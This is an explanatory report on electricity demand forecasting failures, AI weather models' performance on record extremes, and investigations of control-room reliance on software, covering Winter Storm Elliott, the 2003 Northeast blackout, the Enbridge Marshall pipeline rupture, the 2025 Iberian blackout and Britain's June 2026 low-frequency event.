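Winter Storm Elliott is good evidence that forecasts can fail badly in rare conditions, but much weaker evidence that machine learning makes such failures more likely, because the investigators did not compare it with older methods. They also note that some operators' forecasts were too low in four of the five severe cold spells since 2011.

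The inquiry offers some support for the worry about over-reliance. Operators who took part in the forecasting process and understood it did somewhat better than those who treated an outside company's forecast as a black box, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how cold it got in their areas.

### What operators changed afterwards

PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023) recommended improving forecasts for extreme weather and reviewing when such weather should trigger extra reserve. PJM also brought in an independent party to study its forecasting, and PJM later announced that it had adjusted its short-term forecasts. PJM (2024) told a conference at the federal regulator about its work with newer models, including XGBoost and transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. It also discussed bias correction, which in its simplest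 form adds the average of the last $k$ errors to the next forecast:

$$\hat{L}_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\big(L_{t-j} - \hat{L}_{t-j}\big)$$

Correcting a forecast based on its recent errors works when the model has been wrong in the same direction for days. But on the Friday morning of Winter Storm Elliott, demand was below the forecast, so a correction based on those hours would have lowered the forecast for Saturday. PJM's staff made the same mistake when they assumed that the holiday effect would persist.

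FERC and NERC recommended that operators study why they had underestimated demand and prepare for a wider range of outcomes several days ahead. They also called applying AI to data from customers' smart meters a promising way to learn what drives demand.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central United States, plans for forecast errors. An SPP team sorts past errors in demand, wind and plant availability by the weather in which they occurred, then applies matching margins to each hour of the coming week. Before Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, SPP committed several thousand megawatts of mostly gas-fired plants early so that their owners could buy fuel before the holiday. Its peak forecasts were still 9% off, and it needed much more gas generation than it had committed early. It did not cut off any customers.

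### Why averages and prediction intervals gave no warning

PJM's recent record would have looked reassuring. According to FERC and NERC, its peak forecast missed the 3% target on only one day from 1 to 23 December, presumably the 23rd. Even with the two storm days included, the average error for the month would be only about 1.9%, well within the target, if the error averaged 1.5% on the other 29 days. Alison Silverstein, a former adviser to Texas and federal regulators, told S&P Global that average error is the wrong measure for this reason, and that operators should look at the size of the misses.

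A prediction interval is the range within which a forecast says the outcome will fall with a stated probability. As with reserve, an operator might set it from past errors, using a margin $q$ that would have contained 95% of them:

$$\big[\hat{L}(1-q),\ \hat{L}(1+q)\big]$$

The interval is right 95% of the time if future errors resemble past ones, but the calculation doesn't check whether they will. If $q$ had been 3%, PJM's interval for the Friday peak would have run from about 123,200 to 130,800 megawatts, and the real peak would have been 5,200 megawatts above the top. If the errors had followed a bell curve of that width, a shortfall this large would occur on about one day in 1,600 years. A larger one followed the next day, so the sensible explanation is that the interval was wrong rather than that PJM was extraordinarily unlucky.

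More sophisticated methods allow the interval to widen when conditions are unfamiliar. One common approach trains $M$ models and combines the uncertainty each model estimates, $\sigma_m^2$, with the disagreement between their forecasts $\mu_m$:

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(\mu_m(x)-\bar{\mu}(x)\big)^2$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average forecast. If the models differ widely on a strange day, the interval grows. But models that learned from the same three years can share the same gap. Five of them might agree to within 500 megawatts about a freezing Christmas Eve and all be 9,000 too low. Their agreement would then produce a narrow interval exactly when the operator needed a wide one.

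The operator could also widen the interval after each miss, but this improves only later forecasts. During Winter Storm Elliott, widening it after a miss on Friday evening would have been too late to start slow plants for Saturday morning.

### Stale and missing inputs

A model can also fail because its inputs are wrong. On 6 December 2022, ERCOT upgraded its main forecasting software, which is supplied by Itron. Itron's programs forecast about 65% of the peak demand of nine North American grid operators. S&P Global reports that the upgrade made ERCOT's forecasts count the effect of holidays twice. An error like this would have little or no effect on ordinary days, so two weeks of good forecasts would not reveal it.

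ERCOT's staff discovered the problem in the days before the storm and switched to other forecasts, which counts against the idea that operators stop checking forecasts. But the backup system relied on a single weather provider, and an ERCOT forecaster later said that it made larger errors than the Itron models would have. Demand on 22 December reached 73,658 megawatts against a forecast of 67,775. Itron denies that its software was at fault and says that ERCOT had not had time to test the changes thoroughly.

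Stale data about power plants caused a larger error at PJM. Its scheduling software depends on what owners report about their plants. For 92% of the forced outages during Elliott, owners told PJM less than an hour beforehand or only after the plant had failed. Until then, the software treated those plants as available. Companies that pay customers to use less power in an emergency also gave PJM inaccurate figures. They told it to expect a reduction of 4,336 megawatts on Friday evening, and it got about 1,100. On Saturday it expected 7,400 and got 2,400. A better demand model would not have corrected these errors.

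### Rooftop solar and large loads

Control rooms generally don't meter the output of each rooftop solar panel. They see only what customers draw from the grid:

$$L = D - S$$

where $D$ is what customers use and $S$ is what their panels produce. When a cloud bank arrives, $L$ rises even though nobody has switched anything on. PJM's 2023 briefing lists rooftop solar as a source of forecast error and shows midday April demand in the mid-Atlantic region falling as installations grew.

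Growth in rooftop solar makes old training data misleading. Suppose a region adds 1,000 megawatts of rooftop panels a year and they produce 70% of their capacity at midday. In a three-year training set, the average record is 18 months old. A model that doesn't account for the growth will underestimate midday solar output by about 1,050 megawatts and overestimate demand by the same amount. PJM forecasts rooftop solar separately and uses the result in its demand forecast, which should reduce this error as long as its estimate of installed capacity is up to date.

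Large loads such as data centres can also make forecasts fail. Ordinary demand is predictable because random variations among millions of users mostly cancel out. If a million homes each use 1 kilowatt on average, with an independent standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, their total demand averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. A single data centre of the same size could drop from full power to nothing, and a model that uses only weather, the calendar and past demand has no input that could predict the drop. FERC and NERC mention loads that don't follow the usual pattern as a possible reason for the forecast errors during Winter Storm Elliott.

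In extreme cold, the heaters in millions of homes may all have to run continuously instead of switching on and off at different times. The homes then behave more like one large load.

### When operators change the data

In an emergency, grid operators reduce demand by cutting off customers, and the reduced figure may later become training data. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, ERCOT cut off 20,000 megawatts of customer demand, and the meters recorded only what remained. If nobody adds back the missing demand, a model retrained on those days will learn that demand falls in the most severe cold, when it actually rises, so retraining could make the next forecast worse.

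*Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) trains a model on ERCOT's hourly demand from 2018 to 2022 and tests it on 2024 and 2025, which included two winter cold spells and a summer heat dome. The training data includes Winter Storm Uri. Those few days are the most valuable examples for a model meant to handle extreme weather, but only if the recorded demand reflects what customers wanted to use.

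PJM adds the demand that customers cut at its request back into its recorded peaks, including Friday's 136,010 megawatts. The size of these cuts is an estimate, and PJM's first estimates were far too high. In April 2023 S&P Global reported a PJM figure of roughly 140,500 megawatts for the Friday peak, and a lower estimate of the cuts may explain part of the difference. Without this correction, Saturday's recorded peak would have been about 2% too low. The error would have been much larger for the Tennessee Valley Authority, which cut off around 10% of its peak demand that morning.

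### AI weather models and record-breaking extremes

A wrong temperature forecast throws off PJM's demand forecast, as it does MISO's. On the hottest days, PJM's error is about 2,600 megawatts per degree Fahrenheit. Weather forecasters increasingly use AI models that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, so it matters whether these models can predict heat or cold more extreme than any in their training data.

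*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, did worse on such extremes than the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Science Advances* published the study in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. According to Physics World, the test set for 2020 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These figures presumably count each location separately, so one heatwave could supply thousands of records.

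In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explains that the AI models learned from weather between 1979 and 2017, and their predictions tend to stay within the extremes of that period. KIT (2026), the German institute where Zhang now works, lists possible remedies, such as adding simulated extremes to the training data or combining AI with physics.

The study tested models that predict a single value, which may explain part of their disadvantage. Suppose tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 42 degrees Celsius, a record, and a 90% chance of reaching 38. A model trained to minimise its average squared error should predict 38.4. If the record happens, this forecast is 3.6 degrees too low, even though the model estimated the chances perfectly. Testing only on days when records occurred makes this averaging look like an inability to predict extremes,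 and it would also reward a model that predicted a record every day.

Researchers soon proposed fairer tests. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a score based on

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 \, dx$$

where $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be $x$ or less, $y$ is what happened, and the second term is 1 when $y \le x$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The test first turns each model's single forecasts into probabilities, using the relation between its past forecasts and what followed. A model that always predicts heatwaves a little too low can therefore still score well if it reliably distinguishes hot days from very hot ones. The score also gives extra weight to extremes without discarding ordinary days. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative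 forecasts in most settings, and the ranking changed little even at record-breaking thresholds.

By October 2026, stronger evidence for AI had come from models that predict a range of outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. The AI models predicted extreme and record-breaking heat better in every region and at every lead time tested. They missed fewer records and gave more accurate probabilities for extreme heat. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the results. *Beyond the record* (2026) found an advantage for probabilistic AI across most of the weather variables and lead times it examined, even for values beyond local records.

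*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes much of the apparent conflict to differences in how researchers test the models. Results also depend on the type of event. In a talk on the study, Zhang and colleagues said that AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than ECMWF's physics-based model on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

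The 2025 finding therefore still applies to an operator who uses a single AI forecast without correcting it, but it does not show that AI in general fails beyond historical records. An operator can also lose the benefit of a good forecast by averaging it with others. PJM combines three companies' weather forecasts into one. If one company expects temperatures to plunge at noon, another at three and the third at six, the average shows a gradual decline that none of them expects. FERC and NERC report that operators struggled to predict when the coldest weather would arrive. Running the demand model separately on each weather forecast would at least show operators the different possibilities.

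### Testing demand forecasts in extreme weather

Researchers have also begun to test demand models in extreme conditions. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) describes a model that gives more weight to past situations resembling the present one, so that thousands of ordinary days don't outweigh a few relevant ones. In tests with little data and abrupt changes in conditions, the model's predicted ranges of outcomes were more reliable than those of competing models, and it did better at critical times. These results are encouraging, but the method still needs at least a few past situations that resemble the new one.

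*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) evaluates forecasts during extreme weather separately, using data from five grids. It defines a cold snap as at least three consecutive days with minimum temperatures in the lowest 5% for that month, and heatwaves similarly. These events make up between 6.2% and 9.8% of the test hours, or 23 to 36 days a year. That is enough data for a meaningful comparison, but it also means that most of the "extreme" hours are fairly familiar. Winter Storm Uri was about 8 degrees Celsius colder than the threshold, so a model could do well on the category as a whole and still fail in a similar storm.

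Machine learning has done well in some real storms. ISO New England, which had used neural networks for years, predicted its peak demand during Winter Storm Elliott almost exactly. Its spokesperson told S&P Global that the region depends less on electric heating and that its temperatures may have been closer to normal, giving the software more relevant past data. The forecasts were less accurate outside peak hours, when Arctic air moved further east than expected.

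Enverus, a company that sells forecasts, reports that its day-ahead demand forecast had an average error of 1.83% from 26 to 30 January 2026, compared with 3.89% for PJM's own forecast, as PJM dealt with the aftermath of a major winter storm. During peak hours the errors were 1.77% and 4.08%. The company chose which week to publish, so a fairer test would compare the two forecasts over every severe storm of several winters and report the largest errors as well as the average.

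## Investigations of control rooms misled by older software

Before Winter Storm Elliott, ERCOT's staff found a fault in their forecasting software and switched to other forecasts. By contrast, when alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 14:14 on 14 August 2003, nobody reported the problem to the company's computer staff until 15:42. Half an hour later, a blackout had spread to parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some places in the United States had no power for four days.

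FirstEnergy's software contained no AI, but the case is unusually well documented. Investigators had transcripts of the control rooms' telephone calls as well as grid data, so they could compare what operators believed with what was happening at the time.

### Ninety minutes without an alarm

The afternoon of August 14, 2003 was hot, but FirstEnergy had handled higher demand before. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the grid met the N-1 rule just before 15:05 because it could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures.

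The alarm program had stalled at 14:14 while processing an event. The rest of the control software kept collecting correct readings. Operators could have checked these screen by screen but didn't, because they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing important had changed. FirstEnergy had no software to warn them that the alarms had failed. Later alarm-monitoring rules address this gap.

At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still frozen when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every program running, including the frozen alarm program, so they thought they had solved the problem. They had not told the operators about the failures and did not ask them whether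 alarms were arriving.

The silence should itself have been a warning. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* notes that scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in the 90 minutes before operators became suspicious. If alarms arrive independently at an average rate of $r$ per minute, the chance of seeing none for $t$ minutes is

$$P(\text{no alarms}) = e^{-rt}$$

If alarms arrived at random at a rate of 60 in 90 minutes, about one ten-minute period in 800 would have none. Real alarms come in bursts, so quiet spells are more common than this, but an hour of silence on a hot afternoon would still be very unusual.

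FirstEnergy's staff also knew that the alarm program was unreliable. It had failed before, and one employee who had worked as an operator told investigators that the failure did not surprise him. The operators were therefore relying on the alarms more than the program's record justified, even before anyone phoned with conflicting information.

### MISO's state estimator

MISO was responsible for monitoring the reliability of FirstEnergy's area and could have warned FirstEnergy's operators. But at about 12:15 its state estimator stopped producing usable results, because its model showed a line as in service when it was out. An analyst corrected the model and had a good solution by 13:00. While working on the problem, he had switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

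Staff discovered this at about 14:40. By then a line in southern Ohio had tripped, and the model wrongly showed that line in service too, so the estimator failed again. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service. Staff phoned PJM to check 20 minutes later. The estimator was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread out of control.

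Over-reliance explains little of this delay, because the staff knew from 14:40 that the estimator wasn't working and were trying to fix it. It better explains MISO's use of another program, which monitored important groups of lines. That program didn't use live outage data, so after FirstEnergy lost a line at 15:05, it still counted the line as working and gave no warning. NERC found that with correct data the program would have identified a dangerous situation by 15:10.

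### The telephone calls

Between 15:05 and 15:41, FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines serving the Cleveland area. Each had touched a tree, and none was carrying more than its emergency limit.

| Line | Time of loss | Load, as share of emergency limit | Evidence that FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% | None until after the blackout |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32 | 88% | By 15:56 |
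| Star–South Canton | 15:41 | 93% | 15:45 |

The Star–South Canton line had already tripped briefly at 14:27. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility that owned the other end, phoned FirstEnergy five minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm. They discussed the call among themselves at 14:51 but did not pursue it.

AEP phoned again at 15:19 to say that equipment at its end of the line confirmed that the line had tripped. The FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarms and therefore saw no problem. This is the clearest example of over-reliance in the investigation, because the operator trusted the absence of alarms over another company's direct evidence. A minute later AEP decided to treat its equipment's reading as a fluke, so FirstEnergy's misplaced confidence may have misled AEP as well.

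From about 15:35, the operators received calls from a power plant, FirstEnergy's control centre in Pennsylvania and the Perry nuclear plant reporting electrical disturbances. They began to suspect that something was wrong but thought it was "somebody else's problem". At 15:42 one of them told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. Even at 15:56, when PJM warned that another FirstEnergy line, Sammis–Star, was overloaded, FirstEnergy thought that AEP must have lost equipment.

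Some of the confusion came from inconsistent line limits, not from trust in software. FirstEnergy used an emergency limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes for the Sammis–Star line, while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076. A flow of 1,200 would have been 12% over the limit on PJM's screens and 8% under it on FirstEnergy's.

### When it became too late

As each line failed, its power shifted to the remaining lines, including a lower-voltage network not built to carry so much. Lines in that network began to fail at 15:39. At 16:05:57 the protective relay on Sammis–Star disconnected the line because heavy current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. The task force concluded that nobody could have stopped the cascade after that. More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down within about seven minutes.

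Before then, FirstEnergy could have saved the wider grid by cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron. The investigators simulated cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 and found that cuts on this scale would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. Just before the line tripped, a cut of 1,500 megawatts would have been needed. That was about 22% of demand in the Cleveland–Akron area but less than 3% of demand in the area the blackout eventually affected.

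FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for making such a cut. It also had few switches that operators could open remotely to disconnect customers, so a large manual cut would have required sending people to substations. An operator who understood the danger at 15:05 would have had an hour to arrange this. By 15:45, when the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, only about 20 minutes were left.

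### How much over-reliance explains

Over-reliance helps explain why FirstEnergy wasted most of that hour. NERC argues that if the operators had known about the alarm failure, they could have found the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line on their other displays shortly after 15:05. They would also have taken the telephone calls more seriously.

The lines failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them, not because of the alarm failure. NERC considers it extremely unlikely that three such lines would have tripped within about half an hour in calm weather if FirstEnergy had kept the trees clear. In NERC's analysis, each cause of the blackout was necessary, and together they were sufficient. Without the overgrown trees, the alarm failure would not have led to this blackout, and operators who knew what was happening might have prevented it despite the trees.

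Training also mattered, because the operators did too little even after they began to understand the situation. They never declared an emergency or tried to cut off customers. They had learned their work on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance, and had not practised emergencies on a simulator. FirstEnergy had software to check whether the grid could survive another failure, but nobody consulted it that afternoon, even after a 597-megawatt generating unit shut down at 13:31. Working alarms would have given the operators more time, but they might not have used it well.

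The effect of poor communication is less clear. FirstEnergy's operators sat on opposite sides of a hallway and kept separate handwritten logs. One operator's log has an entry for the loss of alarms at 14:14, while the first entry about it in another operator's log is at 15:45. If the first operator wrote his entry at the time, he knew about the failure almost immediately and apparently told nobody. In that case, the main problem would have been communication rather than over-reliance. But he may have added the entry later, and the investigators could not determine whether he had.

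The task force and NERC also differ in their official reports on how much communication mattered. The task force calls the lack of information sharing between operators the most critical factor in why they were slow to put the clues together. NERC treats poor communication in the control room as a contributing factor and says that fixing it would not have prevented the blackout. But it counts the computer staff's failure to tell operators about the alarms as a cause. That distinction seems reasonable, because a clear warning that the alarms had failed would have been more useful than several ambiguous reports of trouble.

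### The pipeline rupture at Marshall

Seven years after FirstEnergy's operators trusted an alarm system that had gone silent, control room staff at Enbridge ignored alarms that were correct. At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Control room staff in Edmonton, Alberta, did not realise what had happened for more than 17 hours. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the pipeline released about 843,000 gallons of oil, 81% of which staff pumped into the broken pipe during two attempts to restart the line.

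Enbridge's leak-detection software compared measured flows with those it expected from a model of the pipeline. In simplified form, it looked for missing oil:

$$\text{missing oil} = V_{\text{in}} - V_{\text{out}} - \Delta V_{\text{pipe}}$$

where $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ are the volumes entering and leaving, and $\Delta V_{\text{pipe}}$ is the estimated change in the volume held in the pipe. The software sounded an alarm when the imbalance was too large. But its estimates assumed a pipe full of liquid. At low pressure some of the oil can turn to vapour and leave a gap, which pipeline operators call column separation. The estimates are then unreliable, and the software may report a leak where there is none.

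The pipe burst during a planned shutdown. Several alarms, including a leak alarm, appeared within minutes. The analyst responsible for the leak-detection software blamed column separation. The leak alarm then cleared because the oil had stopped flowing, and the operators stopped worrying about it. The next shift's leader later said that nobody had told him about the alarm.

That shift restarted the pipeline at 4:04 a.m., and leak alarms returned within eight minutes. Enbridge's rules required staff to shut the line down if they could not resolve column separation within ten minutes, but the shift leader used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill the pipe, and staff pumped for an hour. By then the operator was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,000 gallons had arrived at the other end since the restart. If the rate had been the same for the whole hour, more than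 80% of the oil would have been missing. Another Enbridge procedure required staff to treat a difference of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

Several people suspected a leak. During the first restart, the operator said that either the line had drained or it was leaking. An operator at the receiving terminal told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak and that the analyst had dismissed it. The analyst told the shift leader that the alarm was "false", and the on-call supervisor approved another restart attempt, which lasted about half an hour. As it ended, the operator said that something felt wrong.

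In the morning, a shift leader asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipeline. The manager said no, partly because nobody had phoned to report a leak. Local residents had been calling the emergency services about strong smells since the previous evening, but those calls had not reached Enbridge. The manager did not object to a third restart. Before it could happen, a gas company worker phoned at 11:17 a.m. to report oil in a creek. Enbridge started closing valves a minute later.

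### Over-reliance and under-reliance in the same control room

Marshall was mainly a case of under-reliance, since the leak alarms were correct and the staff explained them away. The staff had some reason to doubt the alarms. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline safety expert Kuprewicz said that 99 out of 100 such alarms are false. Enbridge had also recorded three cases of column separation on this pipeline in the previous year, although none was near Marshall.

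Even so, a 1% chance of a rupture was worth checking. By July 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million. If the cost was proportional to the amount of oil spilled, the restarts accounted for about $620 million of it, and avoiding a 1% chance of that cost would have been worth about $6 million. Most leaks would be smaller, but sending someone to look at the pipe would have cost far less than $6 million. After an hour of pumping with most of the oil missing, the chance of a rupture was surely much higher than 1%.

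The staff also relied too much on the same software. It displayed column separation, a gap in the oil, and they accepted this as the explanation for its alarms. But a rupture also leaves a gap, so the software would show column separation either way. The land around Marshall was fairly flat, which made column separation a less likely explanation. The staff had also been reassured when the first alarm cleared, although these alarms always clear when a pipeline shuts down.

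The analyst was supposed to tell the operator that the software was unreliable during column separation and leave the decision to the operator. Control room staff instead expected him to call each alarm "valid" or "false". When he called an alarm false, they took this to mean there was no leak, but the software's unreliability meant only that they needed other evidence. The NTSB found that the analyst had in effect become the team's leader, although he had no authority over the others. He had been a pipeline operator for 20 years, while the operator on duty had three and a half years' experience.

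Organisational problems made this worse. Enbridge had grown from 89 to 117 operators in three and a half years, and some operators told investigators that average experience had fallen. Operators, analysts and shift leaders did not train together, and the training simulator had no leak-detection alarms. Enbridge had adopted its ten-minute rule after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when staff had also blamed column separation and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour. Canada's National Energy Board also criticised Enbridge for repeatedly misinterpreting alarms and not following approved procedures at Marshall.

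Teaching operators to distrust software would have helped at FirstEnergy, but it could have made the Enbridge staff even more willing to dismiss the alarms. In both control rooms, people settled on an explanation early and used it to dismiss later evidence. They needed an independent way to test that explanation, such as checking the position of a line's switches or sending someone to look at the pipe.

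### What case reports can and cannot show

These investigations show that experienced staff in real control rooms can rely on failed software despite contrary evidence, and that doing so can contribute to a disaster. An experiment with students cannot establish that. But the investigations don't show how often this happens, because investigators study the days that end badly.

A single blackout investigation cannot show how often operators miss silent alarm failures. Suppose alarm programs fail silently 1,000 times across many control rooms, and operators quickly notice 900 of the failures. One of the other 100 happens while power lines are failing, and a blackout follows. Investigators examine that case and find that the operators took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong. They would find the same thing if operators had missed 990 of the 1,000 failures. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed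 before without causing a blackout, and a record of how quickly operators noticed those failures would be better evidence.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew that had seen a fault on a line reported it to FirstEnergy but named the wrong line. The operators checked the line the crew had named and saw power flowing through it, so they had good reason to doubt the report.

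The two cases also cannot show whether AI makes over-reliance worse. A faulty forecasting model may be harder to notice than a stalled alarm program, because it can keep producing plausible numbers while the stalled program goes suspiciously silent. But a learned model might also detect an unusual silence or a large volume of missing oil sooner than a tired operator would. NERC found that operators' inability to see what was happening on the grid was also a common factor in earlier large blackouts, including those of 1965 and 1996. This problem predates modern AI, so to show that AI makes it worse, researchers would need to compare how often operators miss failures with AI and with older software.

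## Investigations of the Iberian blackout of 2025 and the British low-frequency event of 2026

On 28 April 2025, power plants began to disconnect at 12:32, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and a cascade of about 90 seconds then cut off all demand in Spain (25,638 megawatts) and Portugal (5,900 megawatts). Operators had almost no time to act once the disconnections began, whereas FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour in 2003 in which they could have prevented that year's blackout. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

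Britain had a much milder emergency on 23 June 2026, when frequency stayed low for much of the evening but no customers lost power. Some grid operators had been using machine learning for years by then, so it could have contributed to either event. Investigators have not attributed either event to machine learning in their published conclusions, but the main British inquiry has not finished.

### How high voltage spread through Spain and Portugal

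ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel on the Iberian blackout. The panel's chairs came from two operators unaffected by the blackout. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, inconsistent voltage regulation practices, and rapid drops in generator output. These made voltage rise quickly, and generators disconnected in a cascade.

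Frequency is the same across a grid, but voltage differs from place to place. Operators control it mainly through reactive power, which surges back and forth in every cycle without delivering any energy on balance. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which pushes voltage up. Generators and special equipment can absorb it, which brings voltage down. If plants that were absorbing an amount $\Delta Q$ disconnect, the voltage $V$ rises by roughly

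$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{\Delta Q}{S_{sc}}$$

where $S_{sc}$ is the grid's strength at that point, measured by the power that would flow into a short circuit there.

Suppose the plants in a region disconnect to protect themselves when voltage reaches 110% of normal. Voltage is at 107%, the grid's strength is 5,000 megavolt-amperes, and a plant that was absorbing 200 megavars of reactive power fails. Voltage rises by 4%, to about 111%, so the other plants disconnect and stop absorbing reactive power too, which raises voltage again. Cutting off customers, the usual defence against a shortage of generation, can make this worse because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. The OPA blackout model treats voltage as uniform, so it could not have reproduced such a cascade.

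Solar power contributed in two ways. The technology site Hackaday reports in *How Britain Narrowly Escaped A Grid Blackout In June 2026* (2026) that converters at solar farms, which follow the grid's voltage wave instead of helping to set it, amplified the oscillations. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* adds, based on data that manufacturers gave the panel, that many small solar installations disconnected because of high voltage. Small installations can be exposed to high voltage even when voltage on the main grid is acceptable. An operator watching the main grid would see their loss only as a sudden rise in demand.

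Automation was involved, since protection relays disconnect generators without operator action. The panel assessed the settings of this equipment and the performance of the grid's defence plans, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026). But these relays follow fixed rules, such as disconnecting a plant when voltage crosses a threshold, and make no predictions. ENTSO-E's summary does not list a forecast, a machine-learning model or a misleading control-room display among the causes.

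The blackout is therefore weak evidence about either hypothesis. It mostly shows how little a person can do once such a cascade has started, however carefully they supervise their software. Better software might have helped in the preceding hours. For example, the learned voltage controller tested in Jiangsu might have kept voltage lower, although its five-minute cycle would have been far too slow to stop the cascade itself.

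### The evening of 23 June 2026 in Britain

Hackaday, summarising a video analysis, reports that 21,200 megawatts of Britain's generating capacity were offline that evening, 12,600 for planned maintenance and 8,600 unexpectedly. The heat made another 2,600 megawatts of gas generation mostly unavailable, and some cables to Ireland and other countries were down for maintenance. Wind output was low. *Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system* (Young, 2026) reports that wholesale prices rose above £500 per megawatt-hour.

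Demand was also higher than expected. Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), a blog post by the energy analyst Kathryn Porter, compares actual demand with the previous day's forecast by Britain's operator, NESO. Demand exceeded the forecast from 8 a.m. onwards, and by late afternoon the gap was more than 1,500 megawatts. Porter, a frequent critic of NESO, points out that this is more than the 1,400 megawatts NESO must hold against the loss of the largest single source of power.

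That comparison makes the forecast look more decisive than it probably was. NESO holds other reserve for forecast errors, and it updates its forecasts during the day, although it doesn't publish the updates. The error had also shrunk by the evening, when frequency fell. (Watt-Logic notes that half-hourly averages could hide larger errors from one moment to the next.)

An error of this size was not especially rare either. Watt-Logic puts NESO's average day-ahead error at 800 megawatts in the first half of 2026, up from about 600 in the early years of its data, which start in 2021. If errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, an average of 800 would mean demand exceeded the forecast by more than 1,500 megawatts in about one half-hour in 15. NESO gets through most of those half-hours without an emergency. It was more unusual that so few plants were available to cover the error on 23 June.

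Some of the uncertainty came from equipment that control-room engineers could not monitor, including rooftop solar panels, whose output fades in the evening. EIKE's *UK* (2026), a German climate-sceptic group's summary of reporting by *The Times*, adds that many small generators and batteries don't deal with NESO directly. Engineers can only estimate their output and cannot instruct them to change it.

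Frequency fell to 49.657 hertz. How serious that was depends on which limit one compares it with.

| Frequency | Significance in Britain |
|---|---|
| 49.8 Hz | Lower end of NESO's range for routine operation |
| 49.657 Hz | Lowest point on 23 June |
| 49.5 Hz | Legal lower limit for steady frequency |
| 49.2 Hz | Lowest level the standards allow after a credible loss |
| 48.8 Hz | Relays start to cut off customers |

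Automatic disconnection begins well below 49.5 hertz, the level at which Hackaday suggests local blackouts could have occurred. The greater danger was that something else might fail while frequency was already low. If the loss of a large plant would normally take frequency from 50 hertz to 49.2, the same drop from 49.66 would take it to 48.86, just above the level at which relays cut off customers. Frequency could fall further, because generators and batteries that respond automatically would already have used part of their capacity.

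The length of the event matters for the same reason. After an ordinary plant failure, operators restore frequency within minutes. Watt-Logic found that frequency was below 49.8 hertz several times between 18:30 and 20:30, while EIKE reports that it was below this level for most of the hour from 17:30 to 18:30. The two accounts may disagree only because one uses British Summer Time and the other Universal Time, which is an hour behind.

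Since 20 May, NESO's same-day trades over cables to other countries had been limited to 1,500 megawatts per half-hour. Watt-Logic reports that NESO reached this limit at the start of the evening and did not ask for more. It then turned to emergency measures. Ofgem's *Post-event regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* (2026), which sets out the energy regulator's terms for an inquiry, confirms that NESO issued an emergency instruction on the cable to the Netherlands and requested emergency assistance on one to France. According to Watt-Logic, both were meant to cut Britain's exports. Hackaday also credits imports of French nuclear and hydroelectric power. Exporting 500 megawatts less has the same effect on the balance of supply and demand as importing 500 more.

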